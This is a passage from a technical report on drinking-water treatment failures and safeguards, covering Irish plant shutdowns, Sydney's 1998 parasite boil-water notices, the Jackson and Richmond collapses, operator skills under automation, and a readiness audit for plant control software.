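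Four years after the Gorey outbreak, O'Leary (2025), in *Site Visit Report*, found that the plant still had no automatic shutdown linked to the chlorine monitor that verifies contact time. The plant had no motorised valve on its outlet, and Uisce Éireann had no plans to install one because a shutdown might cause airlocks. The concern is reasonable, since Gorey has no reservoirs on its network and a shutdown would soon empty the pipes. But it is a better reason to build storage than to supply undisinfected water, and the EPA again told the company to install the shutdown.

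Until it has storage, the plant can have fewer shutdowns by starting a standby chlorine pump automatically and closing the outlet only if the residual stays low. Gorey also bought a generator in December 2021. People are more likely to notice a shutdown than an alarm. Staff visited Gorey's plant every day without correcting the chlorine, but Vartry's shutdown would have been obvious by breakfast even if nobody had read the text message.

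### How long the storage lasts

Storage gives staff time to repair a fault before anyone loses water. The time available is:

time = usable volume ÷ (demand − water still being produced)

Vartry's reservoir holds 10,000 cubic metres, and the plant produced about 48,000 a day, or 2,000 an hour. Suppose the bottom 2,000 cubic metres are unusable because of sediment, and demand rises to 3,000 an hour at the morning peak.

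| Water in the reservoir when the plant stops (m³) | Time at average demand | Time at the morning peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 hours | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 8,500 | 3 hours 15 minutes | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 5,000 | 1 hour 30 minutes | 1 hour |

The reservoir held about 8,500 cubic metres during the fluoride incident four days later. If it held the same on 6 December, staff had a little over three hours to restart the plant, which stayed off for 3 hours 49 minutes. A plan might allow 15 minutes to answer the alarm, 45 minutes to reach the plant, an hour for the repair and half an hour to run the first water to waste. That totals two and a half hours, which is quick enough only if the reservoir is fairly full and the fault does not happen during the morning peak in demand.

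The outlet pumps should stop or slow down while there is still clean water above the sediment, and a separate alarm should sound well before that. The reservoir also needs a minimum level that the control software cannot change. Otherwise, a program rewarded for buying cheap electricity might let the level fall all day and refill the reservoir at night, leaving only an hour's reserve in the evening.

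Stored water lasts longer when only part of a plant stops. Ballymore Eustace stores about 100,000 cubic metres and produces 320,000 a day, so a full reservoir would last seven and a half hours if all treatment stopped. Only 16 of its 32 filters were affected on 20 August. If these carried half the flow, closing them would have made a full reservoir last 15 hours, longer than the unsafe period.

### Safeguards that someone had switched off

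Irish Water's review of the 26 plants, which serve about 65% of its customers, found that 20 would stop automatically on a critical chlorine alarm and 19 on high turbidity. Ballymore Eustace, the largest, would not stop automatically in either case. The review checked settings on screens and with operators, which can show that a safeguard exists but not that it works.

*Site Visit Report* (Creedon, 2024), which covers a 20-minute inspection at Gorey, answers "Yes" to a question about automatic shutdown when chlorine is too low or too high. Fifteen months later, O'Leary found no such shutdown on the most important monitor. Deliberately triggering the limit would have revealed that it was missing.

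An automatic shutdown can also fail because staff have disabled the alarm that triggers it. At O'Brien's Bridge in County Clare, the ultraviolet system was not working properly from 15 to 18 January 2026, but the plant did not stop because someone had disabled the ultraviolet alarm, according to the Irish Examiner's *Unreported problem at Clare water treatment plant left people at risk*. The turbidity alarm had also been off during three weeks of high turbidity readings. The EPA first heard of the problem on 12 February.

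Staff often have a reason for disabling an alarm. Enniscorthy's new turbidity monitor was out of use because its sample line sometimes ran dry and set off false alarms. A safer design keeps the automatic shutdown separate from the alarm, so that the shutdown still works when staff silence the alarm. A disabled alarm should switch back on after a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and a manager outside the plant should receive a list of disabled alarms every morning.

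## Deciding when to warn the public: the Sydney alarms of 1998

Closing a valve protects people only if the unsafe water is still in the plant. If it may already be in the pipes, someone has to decide whether to warn the town, often on evidence that could be wrong. In Walkerton the warning came four days after the failed tests. In Sydney, by contrast, the authorities repeatedly told people to boil their water between July and September 1998 because a laboratory kept reporting huge numbers of *Cryptosporidium* and *Giardia*, but health officials never found a rise in illness. The notices covered three million people, according to *Sydney (New South Wales)*, an online summary.

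### Two months of notices

Most of Sydney's water came from Warragamba Dam through a plant at Prospect, which a private company, Australian Water Services (AWS), ran under contract to the state-owned utility, Sydney Water. Australian Water Technologies (AWT), a laboratory owned by Sydney Water, did the parasite tests. The state appointed a lawyer, Peter McClellan, to lead an inquiry during the events. The readings below come from McClellan's *Fifth Report* (1998), and the table converts them to a common volume.

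| Results received | Place | *Cryptosporidium* per 100 litres | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Potts Hill reservoir | 2 | Sydney Water told the health department |
| 26 July | City centre | 376 | Notice for part of the centre the next day |
| 30 July | Main city tunnel | 961 | Notice for everyone supplied from Prospect, lifted by 4 August |
| 14 August | Treated water, Prospect | 50 | No notice, because tests suggested that the parasites were dead |
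| 25 August | Treated water, Prospect | about 1,080 | Second notice for the whole Prospect area |
| 27 August | Treated water, Prospect | about 9,400 | Notice extended to the areas of two more plants |
| 5 September | Treated water, Prospect | 500 | Notice for the whole city for two more weeks |

Bustamante, Fisher and colleagues (2003) count three notices, but residents heard at least six announcements that started or widened one.

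The first notice was badly handled. Sydney Water learned of the extreme city-centre readings on a Sunday, but the warning did not go out until about 5.45 p.m. on Monday. On Wednesday 29 July, new results suggested that the contamination might come from Prospect, which supplied up to 80% of the city. According to McClellan's *Second Interim Report* (1998), Sydney Water did not tell health officials for some hours, and it limited the notice to the area fed by the Potts Hill reservoir. The health department lost patience and released an earlier Sydney Water draft covering the whole Prospect area. Sydney Water tried to stop the release and issued its own notice, which covered only the smaller area and left out the word *Cryptosporidium*. Contaminated samples from outside that area arrived the next day. McClellan concluded that the decision to limit the notice "did not reflect appropriate concern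 for public health".

### Were the parasites there?

AWT had the staff and equipment for about ten parasite samples a week, and during the crisis it received up to 60 a day. Its analysts looked for particles of the right size and shape that glowed under the microscope after staining, but some algae look the same. A second stain, called DAPI, shows whether a particle has the internal structure of a parasite. AWT did not use it in the early weeks, so it may have counted algae and empty shells as parasites. A British company had recently issued a boil water notice over a particle that turned out to be an alga.

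Other laboratories then re-tested some of the samples. A sample from the suburb of Rhodes, first reported with 35 oocysts, had none. One from Cronulla fell from 286 to between 1 and 5. Two raw water samples from late August, with 280 and 151 oocysts in ten litres, had none a month later. AWT replied that the parasites had decayed in poorly stored samples. That is possible, but the number of *Giardia* cysts in the Cronulla sample hardly changed, and experts expect those to decay faster than *Cryptosporidium*.

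The plant's performance also casts doubt on AWT's counts. On 4 September AWT found about 10,000 oocysts per 100 litres in the raw water and 500 in the filtered water, a removal of only 95%. In trials on a small copy of the plant, average removal always exceeded 99.9%. Turbidity at Prospect never rose above 0.3 NTU during the events. If AWT's counts were right, the filters let through at least fifty times the proportion of parasites that they did in the trials, while the water stayed clear. The comparison is not conclusive, because the trials used killed oocysts, which may be easier to filter than live ones, and the two September samples were not from exactly the same water.

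A week later AWT reported parasites in the treated water of at least six plants on one day, but the next day's samples were clear. In *Third Report*, McClellan (1998) approved of the health department's decision, based on these results, not to extend the notice to two more areas.

There is also good evidence that AWT did find parasites. A British laboratory and an independent expert confirmed both organisms on its slides, and AWS's own laboratory found them in the raw water. Heavy rain after a long drought had washed dung and poorly treated sewage into the dam, which rose from 58% full to overflowing in under two weeks. McClellan concluded that the parasites were real but the numbers were unreliable. The American consultant Jennifer Clancy, whose firm did some of the re-tests, put most of the blame on AWT in a 2000 article. Both sides had something to lose, since AWS, whose filters were in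 question, had hired Clancy's firm, and AWT belonged to the utility that had issued the first warnings.

### Why nobody seemed to fall ill

If the parasites had been alive and infectious, the illness should have been hard to miss. McClellan cites a trial in which 132 live oocysts caused disease in half of healthy adults. If each oocyst has the same small chance of causing illness, that chance is about 0.53%. A person who drank one litre of water with 500 oocysts per 100 litres would swallow five and have a 2.6% chance of falling ill. If three million people each drank a litre a day, there would be about 78,000 cases per day of exposure.

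The health department looked for illness caused by the water. Laboratories in the state confirmed 12 cases of cryptosporidiosis in July, 7 in August and 17 in September, compared with 404 in March, when swimming pools had spread the parasite. Telephone surveys found no more long-lasting diarrhoea in areas under the notices than elsewhere. The first survey could reliably detect only a doubling of illness from 2% to 4%, which would be 60,000 people across the affected area. Lawyers for people who said the water had made them ill therefore called the surveys too small. But Milwaukee had about one confirmed case for every 545 estimated illnesses. At that ratio, 60,000 illnesses would have produced about 110 confirmed cases, and the whole state had 36 in three months.

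The evidence on *Giardia* is less clear. Diagnoses in Sydney rose from 3 in the week before the first notice to 26 in the first week of August, while the number of stool samples rose only about two and a half times. McClellan attributed the rise in diagnoses to more testing. This is plausible because worried doctors would have asked for the *Giardia* test specifically, and diagnoses did not rise similarly after the much higher readings of late August.

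McClellan did not settle why the parasites, if real, did no harm. Many were empty shells. They may have come from old dung dried on the shore of the dam, or from treated sewage sludge spread on farmland. Some may have been strains that infect only animals. Researchers in Arizona fed oocysts from the water to eight mice and none became infected, but the doses were small and the mice do not catch every strain.

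Even so, he thought the notices were right, because officials had no reliable test for whether an oocyst could infect anyone, and outbreaks abroad had killed people with weak immune systems. This defence is reasonable for late July and late August, but weaker for keeping the whole city on boiled water until 19 September. By then, officials knew that weeks of high counts had made few people ill, if any.

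### How often a positive test is true

The share of positive results that are true depends on how rare contamination is, as well as on the test:

share true = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of samples that are contaminated, d is the share of contaminated samples that the test detects, and f is the share of clean samples that it wrongly reports as positive. AWT's own quality checks provide realistic values for d and f. Of 150 samples with no parasites, 2% tested positive, so f is 0.02. Of 150 samples with parasites added, 8.6% tested negative, so d is 0.914.

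Suppose 1 sample in 1,000 is contaminated. Out of 10,000 samples, 10 are contaminated, and the test detects about 9 of them. It also gives about 200 false positives among the other 9,990. About 9 of the 209 positives, or 4%, are therefore from contaminated samples. The table shows how a second test changes that percentage.

| Samples really contaminated | True after one positive | True after a second, independent positive | True after a second positive, if half the false positives repeat |
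|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 68% | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 32% | 95% | 46% |
| 1 in 10 | 84% | 99.6% | 90% |

The last column applies when the second test shares the first one's faults, as when the same analyst looks at the same alga again. An independent test therefore needs a different laboratory and preferably a different method. Requiring two positives also increases the share of contaminated samples missed, from 8.6% with one test to about 16%.

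In 2006, Samantha Rizak and Steve Hrudey applied this reasoning to drinking water monitoring. They warned that people tend to confuse a test's accuracy with the chance that a positive result is true. A manager who hears that a test is wrong for only 2% of clean samples may conclude that a positive result is 98% likely to be true, when the actual chance could be 4%.

AWT said that its false positives were very small counts, so they cannot account for hundreds of oocysts in one sample. But they could have prolonged a notice. If all the water is clean, a laboratory that tests 60 samples a day with a 2% false positive rate will report about one false positive daily. The chance of a day with no positives is 30%, and the chance of three such days in a row is under 3%. A rule that lifts a notice only after three clear days would therefore keep it in place for a long time.

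### Two ways of being wrong

| | Warning too late | Warning needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Milwaukee, where the notice came two weeks after turbidity rose | Sydney, at least in part |
| Who pays | People who drink the water, above all those with weak immune systems | Everyone in the area, a little each day |
| When the mistake shows | Within days or weeks, as people fall ill | Perhaps never |
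| What officials tend to do next time | Warn sooner | Wait for more proof |

In Sydney, boil-water notices covered nearly the whole Prospect area for about 24 days, or some 70 million person-days. Roughly half the people surveyed drank bottled water. Pharmacies in several districts sold out of a drug for giardiasis, although there was little sign of an outbreak. Sydney Water paid its customers rebates, and people who said they had fallen ill began a group lawsuit. Some people proposed adding ozone treatment for up to A$300 million or membrane filters for up to A$600 million. McClellan advised against both unless further research showed a need.

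A rough calculation shows how sure officials need to be before they warn the public. Suppose a day of boiling costs each person $1 in fuel, bottled water and time, and each illness costs about $240, as estimated for Milwaukee. If the water held 500 live parasites per 100 litres, a notice that 87% of people followed would save about $5.40 per person per day. The notice would be worth issuing if the chance that the parasites were real and alive was above about 19%. The $240 excludes Milwaukee's 69 deaths. Valuing each death at $5 million adds about $860 per illness and lowers the threshold to about 4%.

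Most of the people who died in Milwaukee had AIDS, so advising people with weak immune systems to always boil their drinking water would prevent many of the deaths that make the threshold for warning the public so low. McClellan recommended this advice for Sydney. Officials can then wait for stronger evidence before they warn everyone else.

### Whether people do as they are told

The health department's first survey, in early August, found that 7% of people in the area under the notice had drunk unboiled tap water. The figure was 13% in early September and 20% later that month in a survey of streets where samples had shown high counts. A newspaper survey in mid-September found that 14% had kept drinking unboiled water and another 19% had done so at some time.

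These figures are consistent with people tiring of repeated warnings, but there are other explanations. The later notices lasted longer, so people had more days on which they might drink unboiled water. The third survey covered only 119 people in 34 households, so the rise from 13% to 20% could easily be chance. Even after two months of alarms, at least two-thirds of people in every survey said they had not drunk unboiled water. Sydney therefore provides only weak evidence that false alarms reduce compliance, and no evidence about the effect of needless notices year after year.

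A notice also leaves many people exposed even when most obey it. In a supply area of three million, if 7% do not follow the notice, 210,000 people are exposed, and if 20% do not, 600,000 are. If a utility can switch to a clean source, doing so protects everyone, including people who never hear the warning.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

After the crisis the state gave its Chief Health Officer the sole legal power to issue boil water notices, with advice from a panel of experts. This took the decision away from Sydney Water, which owned the pipes and the laboratory and had its reputation at stake. The state also created a separate authority to protect the catchment, required laboratories to report giardiasis, and accepted that an independent laboratory should do the tests used for health decisions. Sydney Water began publishing every parasite result for treated water.

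The inquiry advised against basing a notice on a single test result. The CDC had similarly said in 1995 that low counts in treated water do not justify a general notice without other evidence, and Milwaukee adopted that rule after its outbreak. Other evidence can change which row of the probability table applies. A positive sample taken in dry weather from a plant working normally may belong in the first row, while the same result after a flood and a coagulant failure may belong in the last.

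Officials also should not wait for a positive test when people are already falling ill. In Las Vegas in 1994, 78 people had confirmed cryptosporidiosis and at least 20 people with HIV died. Investigators suspected the tap water, although monthly samples had found no oocysts and the treatment plant had no apparent fault. The procedure below therefore treats a cluster of illness alone as enough reason to issue a notice.

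| Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|
| Disinfection or filtration has failed and the water has reached customers | Notice at once, without waiting for a laboratory |
| *E. coli* in the water, with a low chlorine residual or no treatment | Notice at once |
| A cluster of illness that matches the area one plant supplies | Notice at once, even if water tests are clear |
| A high parasite count soon after a flood or a treatment fault | Notice at once, then confirm the count |
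| A parasite count with normal treatment and no change in the source | A second laboratory examines the same sample and staff take new ones; the health officer decides within 24 hours |
| *E. coli* in one tap sample, with a normal residual in the area | New samples the same day around that tap; a second positive anywhere in the area means a notice |

The second laboratory should examine the original sample because a new one may come from different water. In Warragamba Dam the parasites gathered in a cold layer that rose and fell past the intake. Contaminated water therefore entered the pipes only at intervals, and a clear sample the next day did not prove the first result wrong. If the second laboratory's result misses the 24-hour deadline, the health officer decides without it, so that the repeat test does not become a reason to wait.

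Software can do much of this work without making the decision. It can pass on failed readings, prompt extra samples, compare the parasite counts with turbidity and filter performance, and draft a notice with a map. The map should include everyone downstream of the highest point in the system that might be the source, which on 29 July would have meant the whole Prospect area. The software can also publish test results automatically, provided each is marked as confirmed or unconfirmed.

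Software should not issue or lift a boil water notice by itself. Acting on one faulty sensor or a mislabelled sample, it could alarm a whole city within seconds, and a correction will not reach everyone who heard the warning. People do delay, as at Walkerton, and plant alarms in Ireland went unanswered for days. A better remedy for delay than automatic notices is a 30-minute deadline and a call list, like those plant alarms need, limited to people with the legal power to decide. Each of them needs to see the evidence and a text that the utility and the health department agreed beforehand, so that the public never again receives two different warnings on one evening.

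The health officer should also decide in advance what will end a notice. Waiting for every sample to be clear is unworkable when a laboratory produces a false positive most days. A more sensible rule is to lift the notice once staff have found and repaired the fault or the source water has returned to normal, turbidity and chlorine have stayed within their limits, and a second laboratory has failed to confirm any remaining positive.

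## Staff, money and inspection: the Jackson collapse

Jackson, the capital of Mississippi, issued about 1,570 boil water notices between 2014 and 2022, roughly one every two days, mostly because its pipes kept breaking and losing pressure. At the end of August 2022 its main treatment plant failed, leaving about 150,000 people without running water. The plant had too few operators, its equipment was neglected, and a long record of inspections had changed little. Any software running the plant would have had the same problems.

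### The O.B. Curtis plant

Jackson's system served about 160,000 people from two surface water plants and a group of wells. The larger plant, O.B. Curtis, opened around 1992 and treats water from a reservoir in two separate lines. One uses conventional filters, and the other, added in 2006, uses membranes, which are sheets or fibres with very fine pores. The membranes were exposed to the weather for nearly 14 years, which shortened their life.

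*Lack of State Financial Support and Local Capacity* (2024), an audit by the EPA's Office of Inspector General, reports that Jackson's operators often worked seven days a week and more than 12 hours a day, and that few of them were qualified to run the membranes. Covering one post round the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Leave and training raise that to about five. Two people working 84 hours a week can cover the same post, so Jackson's schedule suggests that it had about half the operators it needed.

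Even so, the plant did not always have the certified operator on site that state law required. Murphy's *EPA staff found City of Jackson, Mississippi, water department had insufficient staffing* reports that federal staff who visited in March 2022 found too few operators to staff three shifts consistently.

The maintenance manager was often the only person assigned to maintenance, so operators also did repairs. One result was the failure of a $2.7 million system for feeding soda ash, which makes water less corrosive. Humidity hardened the powder, the dehumidifiers were inadequate, and nobody regularly did the extra upkeep this required. The city had to truck in liquid chemicals instead. Operators told the auditors they did not feel able to report problems outside their chain of command, and the plant's managers did not relay the problems in time.

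### One deficiency, then eighteen

The state health department inspected the system every year and scored it from 0 to 5 for technical, managerial and financial capacity. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *State Program Deficiencies and Inadequate EPA Oversight of State Enforcement* (2024) lists the scores and the number of significant deficiencies, which are faults serious enough to require a written reply from the city.

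| Date | Technical | Managerial | Financial | Average | Significant deficiencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 21 November 2019 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3.7 | 1 |
| 4 February 2020 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.0 | 18 |
| November 2020, surface water only | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.3 | 1 |
| November 2021, surface water only | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.0 | 1 |

The record gained 17 faults in 75 days because federal inspectors were now there at the same time, not because the plant had developed them in that period. Staffing had worried the state's surveyors for years, and the membranes had failed integrity tests in several surveys between 2015 and 2017, but the surveyors first called either problem significant in February 2020. They reminded the city about certified operators from 2015 to 2019, but the state never took enforcement action on the issue. Averaging also hid the weakest score. Nine months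 before the collapse, the surface water system averaged 3.0 despite scoring 1 for technical capacity.

Federal officials had little chance to notice, because states send them these surveys only on request. In November 2019 the EPA's regional office called Mississippi's scoring system a "model" for other states.

Jackson had also repeated part of Flint's mistake. In October 2014 it moved some customers from wells to surface water to save money, and neither the city nor the state could show that anyone had done the required corrosion study. Samples taken in June 2015 contained lead at 28.6 ppb, nearly twice the federal action level. The state had the results in July but did not tell the city until the following January.

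### Federal orders, a freeze and a flood

After its inspection, the EPA issued an emergency order in March 2020, citing cloudy water, doubtful disinfection and the state of the pipes. In May it listed 18 violations. It sent the city a longer-term agreement in December, which the city took about six months to sign. Before the city signed, a freeze in February 2021 broke pipes and left tens of thousands of customers without safe water for several weeks. A third notice of violations followed in January 2022, after a fire in an electrical panel had put pumps out of service.

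In late August 2022, floodwater from record rain entered the reservoir and changed the water's chemistry, and the operators could not adjust the treatment to match. Several raw-water pumps also failed, filters clogged, and pressure collapsed across most of the city. Pressure returned on 6 September, and the boil water notice ended on 15 September.

In its emergency declaration, the city blamed the rain and flooding. The flood was real, but plants that draw from rivers and reservoirs have to expect dirty water after heavy rain. Jackson's system also failed during freezes in 2021 and December 2022. Three failures in 22 months, in such different weather, suggest that the plant's condition caused the failures and the weather only affected their timing.

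The U.S. Department of Justice (2022) sued the city on 29 November 2022, 32 months after the emergency order. The same day, with the city's consent, the court approved an interim order appointing Ted Henifin to run the system. Technical staff from the EPA, the state and the city had worked with him on a list of 13 priority projects. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. The City of Jackson, Mississippi*, these included protecting the system from frost and repairing the intakes and chemical feeds. Congress provided $600 million, nearly 12 times what Jackson had borrowed from the state's water loan fund between 2016 and 2021.

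The court paused the lawsuit for six months so the parties could negotiate a permanent settlement. In a filing about three years later, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) was still defending the interim order against other parties who wanted to amend it. Henifin's own reports describe better operations at O.B. Curtis, but his court appointment is temporary and doesn't settle who will staff and pay for the plant in the long term.

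### Race, mismanagement or a shrinking city

In September 2022 the civil rights organisation NAACP and nine residents accused the state of underfunding Jackson because of race. The city's population was 56% Black in 1990 and is now 82% Black, and residents remembered the state spending more when the city was mostly white. EPA (2024) closed the complaint because it found no significant relationship between a community's racial make-up and the size of its loans. The NAACP (2024) rejected that decision. Makani Themba, a local activist, told Grist that "the trust level of the community with the state is so low".

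The EPA's finding is narrow. Its investigators could examine only agencies that receive EPA money, which left out the governor and the legislature, and they said they had not assessed all the causes of the decline. They also compared loan amounts, whereas the inspector general's audit a week later looked at subsidies, the part of a loan that a poor community does not have to repay. Jackson qualified for subsidies of up to 25%, or about $12.9 million on its $51.7 million of loans. It got $1.5 million, because the state capped the subsidy at $500,000 per loan to spread the money widely. A $500,000 subsidy comes to $250 per person in a town of 2,000 but about $3 per person in Jackson. The cap would hurt any big city, whatever its racial make-up, and Jackson is the biggest city in Mississippi.

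The case against the city is also strong. Jackson used only $7.3 million of its first $10.9 million loan, though officials said the terms discouraged them from borrowing. Some sales tax revenue intended for infrastructure did not go to drinking water. New water meters were defective, so the city could not bill its customers reliably, and a settlement of about $90 million did not cover the debt from buying them.

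Those bills mattered more each year because the tax base was shrinking while the pipes stayed the same length. A hypothetical system that costs $50 million a year and has 60,000 accounts must collect $833 from each. If a fifth of the customers leave, it must collect $1,042 from each of the rest. If a quarter of those remaining then receive no usable bill, the others must each pay $1,389, two-thirds more than at the start.

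These explanations are more compatible than their supporters tend to admit. The shrinking base explains why money was short, and the state's terms made borrowing more expensive. Neither explains why a new $2.7 million corrosion system broke down for lack of upkeep. A federal rule that bars states from using the loan fund for operation and maintenance may be part of the reason. Jackson could borrow to buy equipment but not to pay staff to maintain it. A utility that buys a dosing system with a grant can also end up without the money to maintain it.

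### Richmond, January 2025

Richmond, Virginia, lost its water because safeguards against a power cut did not work. The state hired the engineering firm SEH to investigate, and SEH's *Comprehensive Waterworks Evaluation and Cost Estimate* (2025) describes what happened. The plant was in "winter mode", drawing power from one feeder with a second in reserve. At about 5.45 a.m. on 6 January, during a winter storm, the feeder in use failed. An automatic switch called a bus tie should have connected the second feeder, which still had power, according to the local broadcaster WTVR (2025). The switch failed, and the plant was without power for about 80 minutes.

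The pumps stopped, but water kept running downhill through the filters into the clearwell, an underground tank with no overflow pipe, and then flooded the rooms that held pumps and electrical equipment. A plant filtering 50 million gallons a day would need room for 2.8 million gallons over 80 minutes. Batteries should have closed the filter valves. According to WTVR (2025), they were past their useful life and failed at once, and flooding then kept staff from closing the valves by hand.

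| Safeguard | What happened | A test that would have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to the second feeder | Did not transfer | Cut the main feeder on a mild day with full storage |
| Batteries for the filter valves | Failed; not on the maintenance schedule | Disconnect the mains supply and watch the valves close |
| Backup generator | Needed starting by hand; no qualified electrical staff on the night shift | Have each shift start it and run the plant on it |
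| Electrical alarms | No longer reached the control room | Trigger one and ask the operator what appeared |
| SCADA readings | Wrong until midnight | Compare the screen with the gauges on the equipment |

The boil water notice went out at about 4.30 p.m. Normal production returned on 9 January and the notice ended on 11 January. An 80-minute power cut had left the region without safe tap water for five days. According to the Virginia Department of Health (2025), the notice also covered all or part of three neighbouring counties.

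The city had time to prepare, but a draft review by HNTB, an engineering firm it hired, found that the plant's leaders had discussed no storm preparation beyond snow removal, according to The Richmonder's *Richmond took ‘little proactive action’ to prep water plant for storm*. State regulators called the crisis "completely avoidable", the same outlet reports in *State health officials say Richmond water crisis was ‘completely avoidable’*. SEH agreed that untested batteries were the cause but added that neither consultants nor regulators had raised concerns about the plant's design over many years. Its criticism of regulators carries some weight because the regulator was its client. Staff had worked around the flooding risk for decades until it seemed normal.

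One of SEH's main recommendations is to improve automation at the plant. That may be good advice, since automatic valve closure would have prevented most of the damage if it had worked. The plant already had it, but it failed because no one had checked the battery.

### What software needs from the plant

Calibration matters more when a controller sets the dose than when an operator does, because a controller can hide an instrument's errors. If a chlorine analyser drifts until it reads 0.3 mg/L too high, a controller with a setpoint of 0.8 mg/L will cut the dose until the display shows 0.8, while the water contains 0.5. The display will then stay flat at 0.8. Only a separate test of the water will reveal the drift, so someone has to do one every day.

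The supply of spare parts determines how long the controller goes without measurements. If an analyser fails twice a year and a technician fits a spare within a day, the plant loses two days of readings. If each part takes six weeks to arrive, the plant loses 84 days, or 23% of the year. During that time, people have to set the dose by hand.

Backup power has to supply the instruments, valves and computer network as well as the pumps. At Richmond, the batteries for several control computers also failed, and the computers lost their connection. Equipment may also restart in the wrong state, as Gorey's chlorine pumps did. A learned controller should therefore stay off after any power cut until a person has checked the readings and the pumps.

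Finally, someone on every shift has to be able to run the plant without the software, which is harder to arrange than it looks.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with the rest, which tend to be the rare and confusing situations. Between those situations the operator only watches, and their skills fade. People are also bad at watching, and laboratory work had shown that attention to a quiet display drops after about half an hour.

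A controller also hides a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, as when chlorine demand keeps rising and the pump reaches its limit. The operator then takes over at the worst moment, without having followed the problem. Bainbridge added that the first generation of automated plants relied on staff who had learned by running them manually, and that their successors would not have that experience. She concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on operator training, because people so rarely have to step in.

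Later studies support much of this but correct parts of it. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator without automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact despite little recent practice. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. This suggests that a water plant operator may remember how to open a valve but be slow to work out that the turbidity meter is wrong.

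Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments on different degrees of automation. More automation improved routine performance but worsened performance when the automation failed. This harm was most likely once the system moved from presenting information to selecting actions. In a water plant, that would be the step from prediction to advisory mode, so having a human approve each dose may not preserve much skill.

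A study of doctors in Poland (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) is closer to everyday work. After their clinics introduced software that spots growths in the bowel, the doctors found growths in 22% of examinations done without it, down from 28% before. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. Pilots and doctors train more than most water operators, so these results are probably optimistic for a small plant.

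The Jackson and Richmond collapses complicate the argument that automation erodes operators' skills, since neither followed such a loss. Richmond's staff did more and more of the work by hand but still had little practice for a power cut. WTVR (2025) reports HNTB's finding that nobody on site was trained to run the backup generator. Daily manual work does not prepare staff for a power cut, so drills have to rehearse the specific failure.

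### Plants that cannot recruit

Supporters of remote monitoring can answer that Jackson is the best argument for it. Software may judge a dose better than an operator in the twelfth hour of a seventh straight day. Few qualified people want to work nights at a small plant for below-market pay, and Jackson paid its operators below the market rate. Sharing operators among plants would help. Ten plants that each keep one post filled at all hours need about 50 people. A joint control room with two such posts needs ten, and about ten more could visit the plants by day, with some on call at night.

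This is a good reason to share monitoring staff, but plants still need people on site. Pembury's remote control room had no coagulation readings, and a text message from Vartry went unanswered for four hours. Plants that cannot recruit operators often cannot recruit technicians either. At Jackson, a remote expert could have advised on the floodwater's chemistry but could not have repaired the broken intake pumps.

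Whether a plant suits remote monitoring depends on how quickly someone can get there to repair it. If its storage lasts four hours, someone who can repair a pump has to live well under four hours away. An understaffed plant should also start with alarms and automatic shutdown, which need little judgement from the person on duty, and add closed-loop dosing only when it has enough staff to take over and control dosing by hand.

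### The readiness audit

An auditor should complete the following checks before software may change a dose at the plant. The numbers are illustrative.

| Check | Evidence to ask for | Refuse authority if |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing by shift | A year of payroll hours, with each person's licence, compared with the official rota | Any shift had no certified operator, or people regularly worked over 60 hours a week |
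| Maintenance backlog | Overdue jobs, with their age, and a count of spares on the shelf | Any overdue job affects a sensor, valve or interlock the software relies on |
| Instruments | Hand-held readings that the auditor takes on the day | They differ from the screen by more than the plant's stated tolerance |
| Backup power | A recording of a test with the mains disconnected | Nobody has run one in the past year |
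| Manual drills | Each crew runs the plant without the software for four hours every quarter, once a year at night and without notice | Any crew has missed a drill or needed outside help |
| Inspection findings | Test results or photographs for each repair, checked by someone outside the plant | The same finding appears in two inspections running |
| Money | A budget for upkeep covering the system's whole life | Only the purchase has funding |
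| Reporting | A way for operators to raise a fault with someone above the plant's managers | Operators, asked in private, do not know of it or would not use it |

The plant has to pass every row. Averaging the rows would repeat the mistake of Mississippi's scoring system, which let good marks for management make up for a plant that barely worked.

Payroll is better evidence of staffing than a rota, which lists the shifts a utility hopes to fill. Claims that repairs are complete need the same scrutiny. Richmond publishes the status of all 30 of HNTB's recommendations, and City of Richmond's *2025 Water Crisis* (2025) marked several "Done!" by the end of June, including a plan for the failure of a bus tie, a switch in the power supply. Publishing the list is good practice, and few utilities in this report did as much. But a plan like this is finished only when the night shift has used it with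 the power off.

The auditor should also come from outside both the utility and the agency that normally inspects it, because of what happened in Jackson when a second set of inspectors arrived.

Passing once is not enough, because operators leave. The utility must return the software to advisory mode before too few operators remain, since advisory mode needs a competent operator more than closed-loop control does. If it waits until its last qualified operator resigns, nobody will be left to take over the plant. It could, for example, make the switch when two of ten operator posts are vacant, while the remaining eight operators can still run the plant by hand and train replacements.

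## Testing an automated system against past outbreaks

A plant can pass the readiness audit and still install software that would have missed the Milwaukee outbreak. Before giving software any authority, the utility should replay past failures hour by hour and work out what the software would have done. These replays are inexpensive and good at finding missing limits, but they can't prove that the system is safe, because outbreaks are rare and the records of most are poor.

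### The replay method

For each case, the tester asks six questions:

1. Was there a signal, in the water or the equipment, before most people drank the water?
2. Could an instrument of the time have read it?
3. How soon?
4. Would a fixed limit have caught it?
5. What would a learned system have added?
6. Who still had to act?

The tester has to guard against hindsight. At Milwaukee, for example, the turbidity limit that the utility adopted after the outbreak would have been triggered up to five days earlier than one based on its previous records. The tester should set every limit before examining a case, use only what staff could have known at each hour, and apply the same limits to data from ordinary months to count the false stops.

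The table applies the method to eleven failures. The verdicts are judgements based on the inquiry evidence, and most assume the stop works.

| Case | Earliest usable signal | Fixed limit with automatic stop | What learned dosing adds | Who still had to act | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee, 1993 | Cloudy filtered water, about two weeks before the notice | Prevents most of it | Little; the coagulant was new | Staff to supply the city from the northern plant | Medium |
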